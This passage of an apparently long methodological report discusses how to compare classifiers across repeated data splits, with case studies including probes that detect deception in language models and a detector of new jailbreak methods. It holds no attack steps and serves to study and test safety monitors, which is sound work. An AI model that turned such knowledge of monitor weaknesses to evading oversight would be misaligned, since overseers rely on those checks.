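| Pooled lead significant | 5% | 53% | 79% | 98% | Not met (p = 0.11) |

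If the team chose its rule after seeing the two results, it could declare either success or failure. The two rules that A meets also have the highest false-alarm rates.

### Counting significant splits

Requiring significance in both splits protects best against false alarms. It makes most sense when the two tests cover different populations, such as prompts from two sources, and the claim is that A is better on both. If A is better on only one source, the rule still has at most a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the claim.

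Requiring a significant result in both splits lowers the chance of detecting a real effect to the square of each test's power. To have an 80% chance of passing both tests, a team needs about 89% power in each, which requires around 30% more test prompts per split than a single test with 80% power. With five independent splits at 80% power each, all five are significant only 33% of the time.

A less demanding rule requires significance in at least u of n splits. With five independent splits, requiring significance in three gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. An effect tested with 80% power in each split passes 94% of the time, and one tested with 50% power passes half the time. If the splits share prompts, the false-alarm rate is higher than calculated here.

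*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal version for comparing algorithms across several datasets. It uses partial conjunction tests, whose null hypothesis is that fewer than u of the n datasets have a real effect. The p-value for this test is the u-th smallest of the n individual p-values, multiplied by n − u + 1. This version works under any kind of dependence between the datasets, as long as each individual p-value is valid by itself.

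For the 400-prompt study with u = 1, the result is 2 × 0.039 ≈ 0.08. With u = 2, it is 1. The first split's p-value was below 0.05, but running two tests gives two opportunities for a false positive, so after correction the team cannot claim an effect in even one split at the 5% level. Dror and colleagues also use a more powerful version for independent datasets, based on Fisher's method of combining p-values, but here it gives 0.16 because the second p-value is so high.

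Partial conjunction suits different datasets better than splits of one pool. An algorithm may be better on news articles but not on tweets, so the number of datasets with a real effect is meaningful. Random splits of one pool all have the same expected lead, so u is only a threshold for the amount of evidence, and counting significant results is an inefficient way to measure that. The textbook chapter *10.2 Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example of three studies, only one of which is significant. All three estimates lie between about −0.3 and −0.4 standard deviations, and one of the nonsignificant estimates is larger than the significant one. Counting significant results makes the evidence look inconsistent even though the estimates agree closely.

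### Requiring the same direction

Other rules use the direction of the effect and ignore its p-value. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses for habits that a model might learn from it. They group the examples by topic and measure whether a concept, such as refusal, appears more often in the preferred responses on each topic than elsewhere in the data. They repeat the measurement on the odd-numbered examples and on the even-numbered examples. An effect passes if it has the same sign in both halves, and they rank the effects that pass by the smaller of the two estimates.

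The sign rule rarely discards a sizeable real effect, but it lets through many false ones. If there is no effect, two independent halves agree in sign half the time. If the halves' estimates have a correlation of 0.2, as in the 400-prompt study, they agree 56% of the time. A search through thousands of combinations of topics and concepts will therefore keep many that are noise. This is acceptable for Bhalla and colleagues because they treat the results as candidate hypotheses. They then trained a model, and the predicted changes in its responses closely matched the observed ones (R² = 0.9), which is much better evidence than agreement in sign.

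Ranking by the smaller estimate is the more useful part of the method, because an effect that looks large only by chance in one half drops down the list. The smaller of two equally noisy estimates is too low on average by about 0.56 standard errors, or 2.4 points in the 400-prompt study. This bias partly offsets the exaggeration from picking the top of a long list. In that study, A's lead passes the sign rule with a score of 1.25 points.

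Bhalla and colleagues warn that their significance statistics may overstate the evidence when examples share topics, templates or sources. They split the examples into odd and even halves, but this doesn't solve the problem. If two rewordings of one prompt fall in different halves, the halves will tend to agree for that reason alone.

Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, combine a sign rule with a minimum gain. They trained networks to diagnose eye conditions from photographs of the retina, using three training seeds on one fixed split. Before the final run, they declared that they would count a new way of combining the networks as an improvement only if accuracy rose for all three seeds and the average gain exceeded the noise floor between seeds. Neither method they tested met the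 rule on the original data. One lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, with a noise floor of 0.45 points, and the other lowered it by 0.1 points.

Sourav and colleagues' results on an external dataset show why it helps to look at each seed. The second method raised average accuracy by 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.4. That interval came from resampling the test images, so it left out the variation between seeds. The gains from the three seeds ranged from −1.9 to 12.5 points, and only two were positive. The researchers concluded that the gain was real for the models they had trained but not robust to the training seed.

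Their rule mainly guards against unstable training. If the three gains were independent and there was no real effect, all three would be positive one time in eight, and requiring a minimum size makes a false alarm even less likely. But gains from three training seeds on one split aren't independent, because they share a test set. Applying the rule to three split seeds would partly address this problem but would reduce power. In the 400-prompt study, a true lead of 3 points would show up as a positive difference in all three independent splits only about 44% of the time.

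The 400-prompt team did not measure its noise floor separately. The standard deviation of its two leads, 10 and 1.25 points, is 6.2 points, which is larger than the average lead of 5.6 points, so A fails the rule. But two values are too few for a reliable standard deviation, so a team that wants to use this rule should measure the noise floor with additional runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues also count wins, but they use many splits to estimate P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B when both run on the same random split with new seeds. The estimate is the share of splits that A wins. They recommend concluding that A is better if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. The first condition rules out chance, and the second rules out differences too small to matter.

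They simulated this rule and two common alternatives, using variances measured on real tasks and, for the two rules that repeat the comparison, 50 splits:

| Rule | False positives | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each algorithm | About 10% | About 75% |
| Compare averages with a fixed minimum difference | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | About 5% | About 30% |

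The rule that compares averages did badly because of its threshold. Bouthillier and colleagues required the averages to differ by nearly two standard deviations of a single run, a threshold they chose to match typical published improvements. As they note, a t test would adapt the threshold to the variance and the number of runs. The simulation is therefore a good argument against a fixed minimum difference, but it doesn't show that counting wins is better than averaging.

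In the 400-prompt study, P(A > B) reaches 0.75 when A's true lead is about 2.8 points. With more test prompts, A would beat B more often at the same true lead, so P(A > B) depends on the study design as well as the classifiers.

The rule also needs many more than two splits. A won both of the team's splits, so the estimate is 1. Bouthillier and colleagues compute the confidence interval by resampling the observed results. Every resample of two wins is also two wins, so the interval would run from 1 to 1 and A would pass. But two wins are weak evidence, because if two classifiers were equally good, one of them would win both splits half the time. Even with independent splits, A would need to win six out of six for a sign test to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

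### Combining the splits

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2009), in *p-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, developed a way to combine p-values from many random splits of one dataset, because they were concerned that relying on a single split turns a study into a "p-value lottery". The simplest version computes a p-value for each split, takes the median and doubles it. The false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however much the splits overlap, if each p-value is valid by itself. McNemar's test may not give valid p-values for claims about training procedures, because it doesn't account for training instability.

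That guarantee greatly reduces power. However many splits the team draws, the combined p-value is below 0.05 only if at least half the splits have p-values below 0.025. In the 400-prompt study, this requires a typical lead of about 9.4 points. The average of very many splits has a standard error of about 1.9 points under Nadeau and Bengio's approximation, so an average lead of 3.7 points would be significant. Averaging is therefore much more powerful, but it depends on an assumed correlation, whereas doubling the median p-value is valid for any overlap. With only two splits, doubling the median is of no use, because a single split is half the evidence.

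*Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* by Ritzwoller and Romano (2023) addresses the separate problem that two teams analyzing the same data with different split seeds will get different averages. Their method adds splits until the chance that two such analyses differ by more than a chosen amount is acceptably low. For the 400-prompt study, with the same assumed correlation of 0.2, two teams would need about 110 splits each for their average leads to agree within 1 point 95% of the time. Adding splits reduces the variation due to the split seed, but not the variation due to which prompts are in the pool.

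For two planned splits of one pool, a single pooled estimate is usually the best choice. It has the most power of the rules in the table that hold false alarms to 5% or less, and it gives the size of the lead as well as a verdict. It should account for the prompts that appear in both test sets. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the pooled lead rises from 3.1 to 3.4 points, and the 95% interval widens to about −1 to 12 points. Ignoring the overlap would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 7%.

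A pooled estimate can hide an important disagreement between splits. If A led by 15 points on one split and by nothing on the other, the pooled lead of 7.5 points would probably be significant, even though it came entirely from the first split. This is not a problem for random splits of one pool, because both estimate the same quantity. But if the second set of prompts came from another source, A might be better on only one source, and the average would not describe either source. In that case, the team should estimate A's lead on each source and test whether the two leads differ.

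## Experiments on ordinary classifiers

Several research groups, most of them working with text, have changed the data split for real classifiers while keeping everything else fixed. The size of the effect varies widely. A tweet classifier's precision ranged from 30% to 100%, while the ranking of word taggers hardly changed.

### A published classifier with 1,000 split seeds

The real case closest to the 400-prompt study is a 2019 guide to machine learning for public administration scholars by Anastasopoulos and Whitford. As a worked example, they trained a classifier to recognize tweets about a government agency's moral reputation, such as its honesty or compassion. They had 200 labelled tweets, 82 of them positive, and split them randomly once, into 140 for training and 60 for testing. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged tweets that were correct, was 86.7%. They then used it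 to label 26,402 more tweets and compare agencies.

In *Small data problems in political research*, de Vos and Verberne (2021) reran the original code with the original split seed, 41616, and got the same result. With seeds 1 to 1,000, precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 14 points. Only 6 of the 1,000 splits matched or beat the published 86.7%. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put about 80 splits at or above that figure, so the distribution may have an unusual shape, or one of the reported figures may be wrong. Either way, the published seed gave a result well above the average.

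The size of the test set could explain most of the spread in precision, which De Vos and Verberne attribute to an unstable model. The classifier's average recall was 30%. A typical test set had about 25 positive tweets, so the classifier found seven or eight of them and flagged about 11 tweets in total. The binomial formula for 11 tweets gives a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33/11) ≈ 0.14, the same as the observed spread. The effective sample size for precision was therefore about 11, even though the test set had 60 tweets. Safety teams have the same problem when they report precision for a classifier that rarely flags anything.

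The classifier's more basic fault was its preprocessing, which deleted common and rare words. This removed 95% of the text and cut the vocabulary from 1,473 words to 70. A quarter of the unlabelled tweets had no words left, and the classifier labelled all of these as being about moral reputation. Resplitting showed that the published precision was too high, but de Vos and Verberne had to look at the processed tweets to find the preprocessing fault.

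### Ranking taggers on random splits

In some fields, researchers avoid choosing a split by agreeing on a standard one. Researchers working on part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, have long used the same division of a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. This makes their results comparable, but the results all depend on one test set.

In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested how much the choice of split matters when comparing taggers. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best performance of its time, but only six still ran. On the standard split, the six ranked in their published order, and every difference was significant under McNemar's test. They then retrained all six on 20 random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing,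 and corrected the significance tests for the number of splits. They also repeated the experiment on OntoNotes, which contains much of the same text with new labels from a single experienced annotator.

| Comparison | Newer tagger's lead on the standard split | Random splits with a significant lead, original labels | Random splits with a significant lead, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
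| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 points | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 points | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 points | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 points | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Four of the five leads replicated on the original labels. Stanford's lead over LAPOS did not, although it was larger on the standard split than two of the leads that replicated. The size of a lead on one split was therefore a poor guide to whether it would replicate.

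Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger was overfit to the standard split and not a real improvement. On the original labels, their evidence is weaker than the count of 1 in 20 makes it seem. Stanford did worse than LAPOS in only two of those 20 splits, so it may have had a real lead that was too small for the corrected test to detect. With the new labels, however, it did worse in 14 of 20. The choice of labels seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of split.

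These taggers were also much easier to compare than two safety classifiers would be. The standard test set has about 130,000 words, so a lead of 0.13 percentage points is about 170 words. In a test set of 80 prompts, the same lead would be about a tenth of one prompt.

In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) ranked six taggers with a Bayesian model instead of counting significant splits. The model uses cross-validation on two datasets to estimate the probability that one tagger will outperform another, or that the two are practically equivalent.

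### Random splits and new data

The taggers scored slightly higher on random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick suggest this is because they assigned individual sentences at random, so sentences from the same article could end up in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, for example, "asbestos" appears 15 times in a single training article and only once in the test set.

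In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue against relying on random splits. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year. Because the test sets differed in difficulty, they mostly measured the share of a simple baseline's errors that the system eliminated. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks. The largest gap was on detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped, where the system eliminated 81% of the baseline's errors on random splits and 45% on new text. For classifying news headlines, the figures were 68% and 62%.

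Søgaard and colleagues also tried deliberately harder splits. One method trains on short sentences and tests on long ones. Another makes the test set as different as possible from the training set. The second method came closest to the results on new data, with a mean squared error of 0.011 compared with 0.030 for random splits, but it still overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks. They therefore recommend using several independent test sets, or deliberately biased splits if that isn't possible.

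New data can reverse a comparison between systems if it lowers their scores unequally. Søgaard and colleagues give one example. On random splits, a tagger scored 0.962 with a certain output layer and 0.952 without it. On new articles, it scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it, a significant difference in the other direction. More random splits of the original corpus would have kept showing an advantage for the layer. This single reversal doesn't show how often rankings change, and the researchers acknowledge that it may partly reflect differences between annotators.

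Much of this disagreement is about what the test is for, since random splits and new samples measure different things. Researchers use biased splits as a substitute for new samples but disagree about how well they serve that purpose. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites speech recognition work by Liu and colleagues, who found that random splits gave a more comprehensive picture of a model's ability than adversarial splits.

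### How often a split picks the better model

Some systems are much more sensitive to the split than others. *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?* (2022) reports an experiment with three software libraries that find names of people, places and organizations in text. The researchers trained each on 10 random splits. Performance varied by 1% to 1.5% for two libraries and by 4.2% for the third, spaCy. A team therefore can't take its noise floor from a study of another classifier, even one that does the same task.

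*We Need to Talk About Reproducibility in NLP Model Comparison* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the more direct question of how often a single split identifies the better of two models. The researchers chose three language tasks and two similar models for each. They first ran 1,000 random splits to establish which model had the higher average F1, a score that combines precision and recall. They then drew splits 1,000 times under each of several schemes and counted how often the better model came out ahead.

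| Task | Better model's average lead | One split | Six random splits | Six half-and-half splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling who did what in a sentence | 0.38 points | 64% | 67% | 66% |
| Finding names | 0.18 points | 68% | 89% | 83% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 0.05 points | 59% | 67% | 100% |

A single split identified the better model only somewhat more often than a coin toss would, even with corpora of 14,000 to 35,000 sentences. The differences between the models were tiny, and the researchers note that every scheme identifies the better model when the difference is large.

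Extra random splits probably helped so little in Xue and colleagues' experiments because precision improves only with the square root of the number of splits. They blame overlapping training sets, but going from one split to six raised the ratio of the average lead to its standard deviation by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5, and the expected factor for independent results is √6, or about 2.4. Independence makes sense here because the corpus stayed the same throughout and the splits were independently seeded. At the square-root rate, picking the better model 95% of the time on the first task would take around 90 splits, and the answer would still hold only for that corpus.

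In the half-and-half scheme, the researchers cut the corpus into four blocks and pair them into halves in all three possible ways. Each pairing gives two runs, because each half is used once for training and once for testing. The scheme got a perfect score on the phrase task, but the better model's lead there was larger when both models trained on only half the corpus, so the comparison was easier.

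Xue and colleagues recommend a refined version that computes the lead in two ways and keeps the result more favorable to model A. It identified the better model 71%, 94% and 100% of the time on the three tasks. But A was always the better model in these experiments, which gave the rule an advantage it would not have in a study where the better model is unknown.

### Data sampling and weight initialization

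The five-task experiment by Bouthillier and colleagues shows how much variation a study leaves out when it changes only the initial weights. Two tasks involved images, two involved text, and one involved predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune system molecule.

Across the 200 runs for each source of randomness, data sampling produced the most variance. The researchers measured its effect with the bootstrap, drawing each training set from the data with replacement and testing on the examples left out. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the training examples produced about as much as changing the weights. The search for good settings, repeated 20 times for each search method, also added about as much variance on average as the initial weights. Because these sources interact, their variances do not add up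 to the total.

The researchers then asked how well 100 runs estimate a model's average performance when the settings come from a single search. They compared this approach with an ideal procedure that repeats the search in every run.

| What changes between the 100 runs | Number of ideal runs with the same precision |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | About 2 at best |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
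| Everything except the settings | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

A hundred training seeds on one split gave no more information than about two complete repetitions. Varying everything except the settings takes no longer than varying the weights alone. It took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours for the ideal procedure. A team that is already drawing new splits should therefore change the training seed each time too. Small probes train so quickly that the team can usually repeat the search for settings as well.

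### Measuring what extra splits are worth

The most detailed current evidence on when to stop adding splits comes from Eve and colleagues, who measure the benefit of extra splits by the sample gain. This is the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an estimate as precise as the average of K splits. In the 400-prompt study, where each split has 80 test prompts, a gain of 5 would mean that the average was as precise as one test on 400 prompts.

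Measuring the gain takes far more data than a small study has, so the researchers took small study sets from large datasets and kept the rest for checking. They proceeded as follows:

1. Split the study set, train a model and score it on the test part.
2. Score the same model on a very large separate set, which gives nearly its true score, and subtract this from the test score. The difference is the error caused by the small test set.
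3. Average this error over K splits.
4. Repeat with many study sets and compute the variance of the averaged error.
5. Find how large a single test set would need to be to have the same variance, and divide by the size of the original test set.

The simulated experiment used a regression task with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 repetitions. The experiments on real data used Yelp reviews and images of lymph-node tissue. Every split put 20% of the data in the test set. The last column of the table below gives the gain predicted by Nadeau and Bengio's approximation.

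| Learning method | Splits | Measured gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (simulated data) | 200 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Extremely randomized trees (simulated data) | 200 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network (simulated data) | 200 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Regression on random features (simulated data) | 200 | 15 | 4.9 |
| Highest gain on real data | 20 | About 11 | 4.2 |

The older approximation is almost exactly right for the first two methods and much too low for the others. It leaves out how an unstable method's mistakes on the same test example change after retraining, and averaging over splits cancels part of that variation.

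Eve and colleagues derive a formula that shows this. If t is the share of the data in the test set and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors on an example that neither trained on, the gain is approximately

K/(1 + (K − 1)tρ).

Setting ρ = 1 gives the older approximation. With t = 0.2 and 200 splits, ρ = 0.5 gives a gain of 9.6 and ρ = 0.3 gives 15.5, close to the measured values for the neural network and for random features. The full formula has another term, because a test example in one split may be a training example in another. This coupling grows as labels become scarcer and reduces the gain. In simulations with 5 to 100 labels, gains were lower with the fewest labels, but they were still rising at 20 splits for every method tested.

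A team can estimate ρ from its first three to five splits by checking how often the retrained models make the same mistakes on test examples that the splits share. Eve and colleagues multiply this correlation by t and call the result the redundancy. They tested it on 243 held-out simulated configurations. The redundancy after three splits correlated at −0.65 with the logarithm of the eventual gain, and no run in the most redundant third reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. Computing the redundancy requires an error for each example, so a team that reports AUROC would have to use another measure, such as accuracy.

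### What the sample gain leaves out

The sample gain covers only test-set noise, because step 2 subtracts each model's true score and so removes training instability from the calculation. A gain of 11 therefore doesn't mean that the total variance of a result falls to an eleventh.

Training instability also averages out less easily when all the splits come from one pool. The models learn from overlapping data, so a pool that happens to be good for training raises all their true scores together. Eve and colleagues find that subtracting the true scores typically reduces the covariance between splits by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

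The earlier figures for the 400-prompt study were 4.2 points for test-set noise and 3 points for training instability. If extra splits brought a gain of 10 but none of the training instability averaged out, the total standard deviation would fall from 5.2 to 3.3 points, and the variance would fall by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 10. This is the worst case, and some of the instability would normally average out. The measured gains are also for a single method's score, and the gain for a lead between two methods could be different.

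Extra splits can reveal training problems that a larger test set would miss. On the Yelp reviews, with 3,000 training examples, the language model BERT had a slightly higher average score than a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa. XLM-RoBERTa usually won on individual splits, but its training occasionally failed badly, which lowered its average. When each of 50 repetitions used a single split, BERT came out ahead in only 24% of them, and enlarging the test set didn't help. When each repetition averaged 20 splits, BERT came out ahead in 56%. That is still close to chance, but a team that ran 20 splits would probably have seen some of the failures. Which model is better depends on the purpose. XLM-RoBERTa would rank higher on Bouthillier's probability of outperforming, but a team that can't tolerate an occasional useless safety classifier would prefer BERT.

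Eve and colleagues report that averaging over splits recovered the correct order more reliably when the true difference was statistically significant. A significance test within a single cross-validation run detected those differences much less often, and adding splits did little to change this at their sample sizes.

### How often studies use more than one split

Available surveys suggest that many studies still rely on a single split. Eve and colleagues cite a 2024 literature review by Kolasa and colleagues, who analyzed 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare. Those reviews covered 10,963 studies, fewer than 14% of which reportedly used cross-validation. This figure comes from a review of reviews, so it may miss studies whose reviewers didn't record how the models were validated. Some studies that didn't use cross-validation may have tested on data from another hospital,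 which can be a stronger check.

A 2021 review by Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies that used machine learning to detect or predict COVID-19 from chest images. Most had a high risk of bias, and validation on a single held-out set was one of the three main reasons.

Gorman and Bedrick cite a 2018 survey by Dror and colleagues of language research published in 2017, covering the long papers at a leading conference and the articles in its associated journal. Most did not use an appropriate statistical test to compare systems, and many others did not name the test they used. The survey concerned significance tests rather than data splits, but a paper with one split and no test gives readers no measure of uncertainty.

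None of these surveys counted studies that repeated a comparison over independently seeded splits. The healthcare figures would count a study that ran five-fold cross-validation once as using cross-validation, even though it drew only one random partition. The share of studies that drew a second partition with a new seed can't exceed the share that used any resampling, and is probably much lower.

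## Experiments on safety classifiers

Three 2026 studies provide most of the direct evidence on how repeated draws of the data affect safety classifiers. They tested deception probes, a detector of new jailbreak methods, and probes trained on machine-written conversations, and each varied a different part of the experiment.

### Choosing a deception probe on half the data

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether a single probe can detect every kind of deception. They trained 16 probes, each on a different pair of instructions, one telling Gemma 2 9B (a small open-weight language model) to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. Both instructions came before the same simple factual statements. Another language model wrote the pairs, each aimed at one type of deception, such as white lies, bluffing or concealment. The researchers tested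 every probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses.

When they picked the best of the 16 probes for each dataset, the average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.689 for a probe trained with generic instructions. But they scored each winner on the same examples they had used to pick it, which exaggerates its lead. To check whether the choice was stable, they split each dataset into random halves, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. They repeated this with ten split seeds. They did not retrain the probes, so the experiment measures test-set noise but not training instability.

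The best probe on the first half was also the best on the second 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. It was in the top three on the second half 67% of the time, compared with about 19% by chance. The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between the halves, which is 1 when the probes rank in the same order on both and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Examples | Rank correlation between halves |
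|---|---|---|
| Responses to instructions to deceive | 200 | 0.99 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 204 | 0.74 |
| Doubling down on such lies | 204 | 0.20 |
| Average over all ten datasets | | 0.69 |

On the first dataset, the selection step chose the same probe for all ten seeds. The halves used for selection share about half their examples from one seed to the next, so these results are not ten independent confirmations.

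If the noise in the two halves is independent, the correlation between the halves estimates how much of the variation among the probes on one half is real. On the doubling-down data, only about a fifth is real. A ranking on the full dataset would be more reliable because it uses twice as many examples. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts a correlation r between halves into the correlation expected between two full-sized datasets. It raises the average correlation from 0.69 to about 0.82, but the doubling-down correlation only from 0.20 to about 0.33.

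Natarajan and colleagues observe that the ranking is least stable where AUROCs are low. The size of the gap between probes is a more likely explanation, because noise can reverse small gaps more easily than large ones. The best probe beat the generic one by 0.32 on the known-facts data but by only 0.16 on the doubling-down data. Low AUROC doesn't fully explain the instability, since the best probe scored 0.697 on known facts and 0.727 on doubling down. Dataset size can't be the reason, since all three datasets in the table have about 200 examples.

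Chance could account for a good part of that 0.16. With about 200 examples, the standard error of one probe's AUROC on the doubling-down data is about 0.04. If all 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.07 above the average by chance. The actual advantage from chance is probably smaller, because the probes share test examples and therefore tend to make the same errors.

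The researchers also tested the probes on newly generated datasets, one for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe aimed at a dataset's type of deception ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance. It beat the generic probe on 12 of the 16 (two-sided sign test, p = 0.08). Matching a probe to the type of deception therefore seems to help, but the evidence that a matched probe beats a generic one is not strong.

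### Two sets of splits for a jailbreak detector

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) repeated an evaluation on newly seeded splits. Its detector, Persist-3, monitors a stream of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a model give harmful answers. It raises an alarm when none of its known attack methods can account for the recent prompts. The researchers held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and measured the detection rate. This is the share of streams with a switch to the held-out method in which the detector raised an alarm after the switch.

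The split seed determined which examples from a stored pool went into training (50%), calibration (25%) and testing (25%). The original evaluation used five seeds, and the second used five new ones on the same pool. For the second evaluation, the researchers set the alarm threshold again by the same rule but did not retune the detector.

| | Original five seeds | New five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (95% interval) | 0.467 (0.352 to 0.623) | 0.414 (0.282 to 0.589) |
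| False alarms on streams from one known method | 0 of 1,835 | 10 of 2,425 |
| False-alarm rate when streams switch between known methods | 3.5% | 4.4% |

The right comparison for 0.414 is 0.467, which comes from the same short-stream test. The detection rate of 0.458 in the paper's main results comes from a different test, with much longer streams and a stricter limit on false alarms.

The two intervals overlap almost completely, but this doesn't show that the splits agree. Qian and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the attack methods, some of which are much easier to detect than others. Both evaluations used the same eleven methods, so most of that uncertainty cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Comparing the rates for each attack method would better test whether the drop of 0.053 is larger than the noise between splits.

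The false alarms show more clearly how one set of splits can mislead. The original splits produced none in 1,835 streams. If those streams were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 0.16%, but the rate on the new splits was 0.41%. The threshold was slightly lower the second time, which may explain part of the increase. The streams also reuse prompts from a limited test pool, so they contain much less information than 1,835 independent tests, and counting them as independent would make a team too confident in the original result.

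In both evaluations, attack methods that differed more from their closest known method were easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.98. Both correlations come from the same eleven methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that the pattern would hold for other methods.

Qian and colleagues describe the first evaluation as exploratory because they designed its split after seeing earlier detection results. They fixed the protocol for the second before computing its detection rates, and they call it a robustness check that is "not an independent dataset". They report the two separately and don't pool them. Pooling would give a more precise estimate but would mix an exploratory result with one from a protocol fixed in advance.

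Qian and colleagues report results on the new splits only for Persist-3, so the second evaluation did not repeat the paper's comparison between detectors. In the long-stream test, a rival detector that uses the whole history of a stream had a detection rate of 0.648, compared with 0.458 for Persist-3. The new results show how much Persist-3's score changed, but not whether the rival would still score higher.

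### Changing the prompt that writes the training data

Teams often train probes on synthetic conversations, which a language model writes in response to a generator prompt. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much the probes depend on that prompt and how much on which of the resulting conversations they are trained on.

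For each of six test datasets, Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 write five generator prompts. One imitated the dataset closely, and the other four changed features such as the subject or the length of the conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote 600 conversations from each prompt. Checkervarty trained probes on random draws of 10 to 590 of these conversations, with eight draws at each size, and kept the test examples fixed.

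With 590 training conversations, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst prompts ranged from 0.01 on one dataset to 0.23 on another. The standard deviation in AUROC between draws from the same prompt was 0.004 to 0.016.

One of these figures is a range and the other a standard deviation, so they are not directly comparable. Five values from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so noise of this size would produce gaps of about 0.01 to 0.04. That is enough to explain the smallest gap between prompts but not the largest.

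The draws are also nearly identical, since any two draws of 590 conversations from a set of 600 share at least 580. Completely new sets of 590 from the same prompt would vary up to √60 ≈ 7.7 times as much if all the measured spread came from the choice of conversations. The standard deviation would then be 0.03 to 0.12. At the upper end of that range, even a gap of 0.23 between five prompts would not be surprising.

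Checkervarty's learning curves reduce this problem because they include small draws that hardly overlap. The curves show how AUROC rises with more training data and where it levels off. Noise between draws accounts for about 4% of the variance in that final level, and differences between the six datasets account for 58%. The remaining 38% or so comes from the generator prompts and anything else the analysis doesn't separate. The prompt probably matters more than the draw, but how much more is unclear.

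The experiment also does not measure the effect of ordinary rewording, because four of the five prompts were deliberately different and the model that wrote them had read the test data. Small wording changes by a team that had not seen the test data might matter less.

### Why reseeding cannot reveal this bias

Suppose that a probe trained on draw k from generator prompt j has an AUROC of

Yⱼₖ = μ + bⱼ + eⱼₖ,

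where μ is the average over all the prompts a team might have used, bⱼ is the effect of the prompt it did use, and eⱼₖ is the noise from the draw. Two draws from the same prompt differ by eⱼ₁ − eⱼ₂. The bias bⱼ cancels, so it never appears in the spread between draws. Averaging more draws removes the noise but moves the result toward μ + bⱼ rather than μ.

More data from the same prompt doesn't remove the bias and can increase it. In one of Checkervarty's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote conversations to train a probe that detects whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The prompt given to Llama described only that concept, not the test data. Average AUROC rose to 0.778 with 80 conversations, then fell to 0.712 with 590. The probe may have learned features of Llama's writing that were absent from the test data.

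To separate the effects of synthetic data's quality and quantity, Checkervarty trained probes on the same kind of conversation as each test dataset, using either examples from the original sources or machine-written imitations. As the training data grew, probes trained on the original sources approached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on imitations typically levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, depending on the concept. More samples did not close the gap, which Checkervarty attributes to how the language model wrote each kind of conversation.

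The same thing could happen in the 400-prompt study. Suppose one generator prompt had produced all 200 harmful prompts, and most of them opened with a greeting that the harmless prompts lacked. Classifier A could learn to flag the greeting and would then do well on every split, because every test set would contain it. A fresh sample from another source would expose the problem. If the pool already contains several sources, the team can hold out one at a time, as Qian and colleagues did with attack methods.

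Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, training facts, model layers and ways of selecting tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. A new split seed changes neither the instructions nor the source of the facts, so a probe could look stable across splits and still depend heavily on the wording of its instructions.

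The sampling seed causes a similar problem in pools of model responses. At the rates *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports for temperature 1.0, a model could switch between refusing and complying on 48 to 96 prompts in a pool of 400 across five sampling seeds. Resplitting reuses the stored responses and their labels, so it can't detect these changes. The team would have to generate the responses again.

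### Comparisons on one test set

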